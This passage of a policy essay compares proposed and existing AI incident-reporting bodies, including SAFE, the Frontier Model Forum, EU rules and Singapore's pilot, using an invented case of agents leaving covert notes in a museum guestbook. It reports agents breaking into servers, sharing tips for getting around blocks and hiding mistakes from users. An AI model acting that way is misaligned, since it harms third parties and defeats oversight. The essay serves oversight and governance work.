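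The small number of developers is a bigger difficulty, because no reporting system can hide one frontier developer among so few the way ASRS hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands. The developers are also direct rivals, and Wei and Heim doubt that they would join a voluntary system any more readily than the railways did. The industry also has no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. However, small numbers would make inspection easier. The IAEA has to cover the nuclear activities of around 180 countries, whereas a modest team could visit every frontier developer several times a year, although getting access would be difficult.

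AI incidents also leave no physical evidence comparable to the ratio of americium to plutonium. A government can't change the rate at which plutonium decays, and a laboratory in another country can identify a virus from one patient. An AI agent leaves mostly text and network addresses, which an operator can change and a hoaxer can copy. Without physical evidence, or visitor logs as open as DseWiki's, outsiders will more often have a reasonable suspicion that only the developer's records can confirm or rule out.

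No inspector has an agreed right to see those records in every country. The European Commission comes closest, since it can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU and evaluate the models itself. In the US, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both a system for reporting harmful events and independent checks on companies' safety claims. California's SB 53 created the reporting channel but no inspector. Outside evaluators such as METR work inside developers by invitation, whereas nuclear safeguards don't rely on operators inviting inspectors in.

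AI systems change faster than the equipment covered by many other reporting schemes. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a mechanic's report of a fault this year may save lives in 2045, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that agents combine tools, other agents and outside data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing. Wei and Heim point out that developers can often patch a security hole but may find unsafe behaviour harder to remove from a model.

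This is a reason for faster reporting, but old reports can still be useful. WHO issued a working definition of a SARS case on 15 March 2003, before anyone had identified the virus, and doctors in many countries could use it immediately. A similar definition for agents could use signs that outsiders can observe, such as unexplained writing to a public site, without waiting for an explanation of the model's motives. Faults in an agent's surroundings may also outlast any one model. Irregular's test environment gave internet access to models from four companies, and a quick warning from any one of them would have helped the other three.

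## Who could run a shared record

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were the four companies that used Irregular's faulty test environment. They could already warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, since all four are members and take part in its sharing scheme. But by their public accounts, Anthropic checked its tests because of OpenAI's announcement, and Google heard about its incidents from Irregular.

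Several other bodies could keep a shared record, although most exist only in drafts or speeches. They differ most when a developer doesn't want to report, and applying the same invented case to each can show how. Agents in a developer's training run leave notes for one another in a small museum's online guestbook. The developer's staff notice, stop the agents, decide the matter is minor and tell nobody. The volunteer who runs the museum's website has three weeks of server logs with the notes' text, times and source cloud addresses, but can't tell whose agents wrote them.

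What happens next depends on who may report, whether evidence from outside the developer is accepted, who can read the record, what protects people who report, and who decides what to publish.

### Bodies run by the developers

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately limits members to using the information they receive for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models or preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a flaw in a competitor's model therefore can't use the information to improve its own sales. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no example or count.

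The museum case would probably never reach the other members. The agreement covers threats, defined as attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Notes in a guestbook are neither. It also covers flaws that compromise a model's safety, and the developer could file the case as one of these but isn't obliged to. The volunteer isn't a member and can't file anything. Even if the developer did share the case, the information would go to five other companies but not to the museum.

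Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a body with more authority. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in mid-September that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed further reports that the body would write the rules for pre-release tests, incident reports and auditor certification.

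The companies modeled their authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but the law requires most brokerages to join, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel firms. By late September, the companies had not set out any enforcement powers for their authority, and joining would be voluntary.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the government involved. According to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

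It would be worth copying FINRA's rule that brokerages must report listed problems within 30 days of when they knew or should have known about them. If the duty started only with awareness, a developer could avoid reporting by never searching its logs. The "should have known" standard removes much of that advantage.

In the museum case, the developer knew about the incident. The new authority would detect such a case only if its standard covered unauthorised writing on other people's websites and a certified auditor read the training logs. If both conditions were met, the developer's opinion that the matter was minor wouldn't settle it. The volunteer would still have nowhere to send the museum's logs, and a developer outside the authority could ignore the standard.

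### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal comes mainly from companies that use, secure or supply AI systems. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a week-old coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, hosts the public comments.

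Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out which events members would have to report. They include an AI system getting into someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Certain near misses count as well. The deadlines are:

| Deadline | What the member does |
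|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Sends a confidential report to the exchange |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report "when appropriate" |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 30-day report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. Those constraints are broad enough to justify almost any delay a company's lawyers wanted. An unconditional public notice that an incident occurred, with details to follow, would be harder to postpone.

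The draft is much stricter about motive and requires members to report an incident even if the model believed its surroundings were simulated. Google excused Gemini's break-ins on roughly that ground, but under the draft it would have had to send the exchange a confidential report within days.

Members would also have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent works like an aircraft's flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. The comparison fits the recording itself, but government investigators take an aircraft's recorder after a crash, while an AI developer keeps its own.

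A developer in SAFE could not withhold the museum incident just because it thought the notes were minor. It could still argue that its agents were authorised because a guestbook invites anyone to write in it. The draft needs a line about agents that use a third party's site for a purpose its owner never intended. If the event counted, the developer would notify the museum promptly.

The volunteer might be able to report too, since the draft invites independent researchers and infrastructure operators to take part. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that ordinary channels for software vulnerabilities don't suit such cases. When a model uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to number. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable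 reports, because companies rarely publish them.

All of this assumes that the developer has joined. In October, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to it. Asked whether the alliance was only symbolic, Mark Weatherford of Nvidia said that its success depended on the participants, and that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. But adding more banks and software firms wouldn't provide transcripts from OpenAI's training runs.

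Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups and rent out the machines on which agents run. If the museum's visitors came from one of their clouds, that company could find out which customer was responsible. Customer confidentiality would probably stop it from telling the exchange unless the contract allowed it to.

The alliance's support for open models may deter some developers. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open models as a foundation of secure AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed ones. They would be reporting their worst failures to a group that campaigns for their competitors' approach. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises neutral governance and equal treatment of open and proprietary systems. That promise was still untested in early September, when the alliance's website listed SAFE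 as a request for comments.

SAFE also offers no safe harbour. California has sued OpenAI and quoted its safety publications, so a company's lawyers would now ask whether a court could obtain the company's reports to the exchange. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. That may have been true in August, before the lawsuit, among companies that had chosen to join.

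Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* that SAFE has no equivalent to NASA. Pilots trust the aviation system partly because NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in their reports, whereas governments could join SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons from them to be public, with narrow exceptions that expire. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it wouldn't be the only judge of whether publication was safe, which makes his rule better than "when appropriate".

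A reader of Accascina's article replied that pilots file reports partly because they get limited immunity, and that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same after the summer's disclosures. This is a strong objection, but lawmakers might accept a narrower protection, such as one that bars prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but still lets them investigate the event.

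### Governments and the Singapore pilot

Government bodies have an advantage over any club because they can demand answers. So far they have set a high threshold for reporting and shared little. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, while California officials said the event didn't meet the state's threshold. That break-in involved 41 servers, so a smaller incident like the guestbook one would certainly fall below the threshold too.

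EU law doesn't require an outside investigation of an incident either, and it doesn't require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. So the European Commission may hold a thorough file on Hugging Face that no other developer can learn from.

The Commission has one way to get evidence that a company would rather keep to itself. Since November 2025, its AI Office has run a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers and suspect a breach of the AI Act. An employee who disagreed with the silence about the museum could use it, but the silence probably wouldn't breach the Act, so the office might have no grounds to pursue the tip.

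Three of the seven changes GovAI recommends would alter the outcome for the museum. Two would extend reporting duties to near misses and to models in training, testing and internal use. The third would require developers to make their agents easier to trace. For instance, if an agent's web requests carried an identifier, the volunteer could look up the operator in an afternoon. The identifier would help trace careless agents, but not agents that removed it to get around a block.

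Australia has gone furthest towards new duties since the Medicare break-in. On 10 November its government said it would create an AI safety regulator and require developers to report AI security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government's review of the break-in made 18 recommendations. Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), includes reporting deadlines that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and so could apply to the museum case.

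The review also recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendations, but Piper Alderman points out that it didn't promise in its announcement to limit how officials could use the reports. Australia already makes that promise to companies that report ordinary cyberattacks to its cybersecurity coordinator, which it could use as a model. The government also gave no starting date and didn't say which companies would be covered.

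Singapore's proposal is international and much looser. At an online meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The meeting, which Norway's prime minister, Finland's president and others also attended, followed up on a call for control and international oversight of frontier AI. The leaders of 20 countries and the European Union made that call on 21 September, and eleven more countries later endorsed it.

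Countries would take part voluntarily. They would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong noted that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses that use the models also see failures and near misses. In CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, Wong added that countries could share what they learn from these while respecting security and commercial sensitivities.

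This is the only government plan described here that starts with evidence from outside the developers. If the museum's country took part, the volunteer could send the logs to a national contact, who would pass a summary to the other countries. A library in one of those countries might recognise the same odd phrases in its own logs. But nobody would have the developer's transcripts, and the pilot wouldn't give anyone the power to ask for them.

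A possible remedy is to follow WHO's procedure for outbreaks, in which WHO can take an unofficial report to the government concerned and expect an answer within 24 hours. A participating country could take the museum's evidence to the developer's home government in the same way, if that government had joined. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, and press accounts of the October meeting don't name either country among the participants.

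Britain's AI Security Institute publishes findings from its own tests and funds the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' posts. A shared record would need both kinds of evidence, but neither gives the museum anyone to ask about its logs.

### A coordinator that developers don't control

Banks, hospitals and power companies in the US already exchange warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres. Analysts at these centres, which are usually nonprofits, collect reports from members, remove identifying details and warn the other members. The first centre appeared after a presidential directive in 1998. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

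Such a centre would be good at spreading a warning about a hostile website or a stolen key. Its members usually report attacks that others have made on them. A developer reporting its own agents may instead be disclosing that its systems attacked other organisations, and the members' trust in one another wouldn't necessarily extend to that.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a coordinator that routes reports to groups of defenders who are independent of the developer that filed them. The title borrows a term from bank regulation for watching the whole financial system as well as each bank. Independence matters because it lets these groups judge for themselves how serious an event is. For example, people who run small websites may recognize a technique that could fill all their pages with rubbish in what the developer considers a few hundred harmless notes.

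The coordinator would have nothing to pass on in the museum case if it accepted reports only from developers. Accepting outsiders' logs as well would let it help before anyone knew whose agents were involved. Analysts could extract a few distinctive phrases and the pattern of visits from those logs and send them to website hosts, who would search their own logs and block the traffic.

The coordinator could also send the phrases and times to every frontier developer and ask whether they appear in its records. Each developer would have to answer yes, no or "not searched". After a few weeks, the coordinator would publish the answers and name any developers that hadn't replied. Outsiders would then know which companies had searched, so a developer could no longer appear unaware of an incident by staying silent.

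This might also change the developer's decision. In the earlier invented example, a developer kept quiet when the chance of exposure was 20% and published when it was 50%. A coordinator with the museum's logs could plausibly raise the chance by that much. If a false "no" came out, it would probably hurt the company more than silence would have, because the company could no longer say that nobody had asked.

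Bollinger and colleagues would put more effort into finding incidents. They propose a federated monitoring body, made up of several centres that follow common rules and are funded from outside the AI industry. It could compare the museum's logs with public scans and archived pages, much as volunteers did for the German wiki, and could keep doing so after the volunteers had gone back to their jobs. It might narrow the suspects to one company but, like the volunteers, it could confirm the match only with the developer's records.

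People who supply outside evidence need protection as well. Developers' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can discourage researchers from looking for faults. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that companies promise not to act against researchers who work in good faith and follow the company's published rules. That promise wouldn't much help a volunteer who needs a lawful way to share logs containing ordinary visitors' addresses. A coordinator could help by accepting only the suspicious entries.

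The table gives each design's answers to the five questions. The last row describes a coordinator that accepts outsiders' evidence, which would need new rules in most countries.

| Body | Who reports | Does outside evidence get in? | Who can see the record | Protection for reporters | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (pilot) | Six member companies | No | Members | Limits on how recipients use reports | The Forum and its members |
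| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Developers that take part | Perhaps through auditors | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| SAFE (draft) | Members, which could include researchers and cloud companies | Yes | The exchange; affected organisations | Confidentiality, no legal protection | The reporting company for its own report; the exchange for shared lessons |
| European Commission (running) | Developers, by law; insiders through a separate channel | Partly | The Commission and national authorities | Confidentiality; legal protection for whistleblowers | Mostly the Commission |
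| Singapore pilot (proposed) | Countries that take part | Yes, from users of AI | Countries that take part | Respect for commercial and security concerns | Undecided |
| Independent coordinator (proposed) | Developers and outsiders | Yes | Defenders; the public for lessons | A safe harbour, if lawmakers grant one | The coordinator |

The independent coordinator is the only option that would get the volunteer an answer from the developer, but it has no budget or legal basis. SAFE is the next best option because its draft would at least require a member to notify the museum.

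### Antitrust, leaks and capture

Companies often cite competition law as a reason to be cautious about sharing information with rivals. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, for example by fixing prices or jointly refusing to deal with a supplier. Exchanging facts about a safety fault is normally legal. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

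Companies take on legal risk when they go beyond sharing information and make decisions together. Suppose the four developers that used Irregular had met to discuss its faulty environment. They could have safely told one another about the open internet connection, but agreeing not to hire Irregular again could have given the company grounds to sue them for a boycott. Discussing a delay to a release until a fault was fixed would also carry risk, even if the delay was good for everyone. The Forum had lawyers design its scheme with these limits in mind.

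A coordinator reduces the antitrust risk, because each company receives the same report and then decides alone how to respond. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also exempts American companies from antitrust claims when they exchange threat information for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would cover the address of a server that agents had used in a break-in, but probably not a model's habit of hiding its mistakes from users, because that doesn't threaten anyone's network. Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so it isn't a reliable basis for a permanent record.

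The planned standards authority raises a larger competition problem than any exchange of reports would. Three leading developers would help decide which models need testing and what their makers must report. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that this would keep out competitors, particularly developers of open models. Compulsory incident reporting costs little compared with training a frontier model, but auditors and test programmes could be expensive for a small company.

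Leaks would do the most damage to SAFE as drafted, because its members would preserve prompts, traces and credentials and include some of that material in reports. Anyone who stole the collection could learn how to use agents to break into companies. Members might also stop reporting after a single leak. The safest arrangement leaves the full evidence with each company and gives the coordinator only what it needs to match cases.

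Matching can work without anyone handing over readable text. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code, and the same text always produces the same code. The coordinator could convert the museum's guestbook notes into codes and send them to every developer. Each developer would then convert the notes in its own transcripts and look for identical codes. The method fails if the agent changed a single character, and anyone with the codes can recover a short, common phrase by guessing it and checking whether its code matches. It also relies on each developer to run the search honestly.

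Public entries also need care because agents with web access can read them. An entry that explained step by step how one agent got around a block could show other agents how to do it. The German wiki's agents were already sharing such tips with each other, and a well-organised public database would be easier to search than their posts.

Members can gain control of a body through its staff and funding without breaking any rule. 李 reported that the planned authority's working group had discussed Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, as possible scientific advisers, though it hadn't approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject well. But METR already evaluates models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and if its founder also advised the body that certifies evaluators, the same small group of people would be setting the standards and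 working under them.

SAFE has a commercial version of the problem. Several of the companies that drafted it sell security products, so its recommendations for shared controls could end up describing what they already sell. Independent governance and funding from outside the industry would help in both cases, but public funding brings its own pressures. Australia, for example, wants to regulate frontier developers but is also promoting itself as a site for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a huge one on the outskirts of Sydney.

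### Countries that stay out

A reporting scheme can cover companies whose home country stays out of it. Australia intends to apply its rules to every frontier developer that wants to operate there. The EU's rules already apply to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, so an American developer that sells there has to answer to the European Commission whatever the US government decides.

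A regulator's power to fine developers and demand their logs is less useful when anyone can download the model. Moonshot AI, for example, may have no Australian office to fine, and may have no logs to hand over when someone runs its Kimi K3 model on their own computer. A shared record would have to rely more on evidence from victims and public websites to cover these incidents, and would miss them entirely if it accepted only developers' reports.

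Countries also need one place to send what they find. Accascina suggests that the OECD, among others, should help define categories and distribute lessons. The OECD may also be the most practical host for a first version of the record, because it already runs an incidents monitor and has a common reporting framework, and its members include the United States, Britain, Australia and most of the EU. China and Singapore aren't members, so they would need a separate agreement to take part. The OECD would also have to hire editors to merge duplicate entries in its automated monitor.
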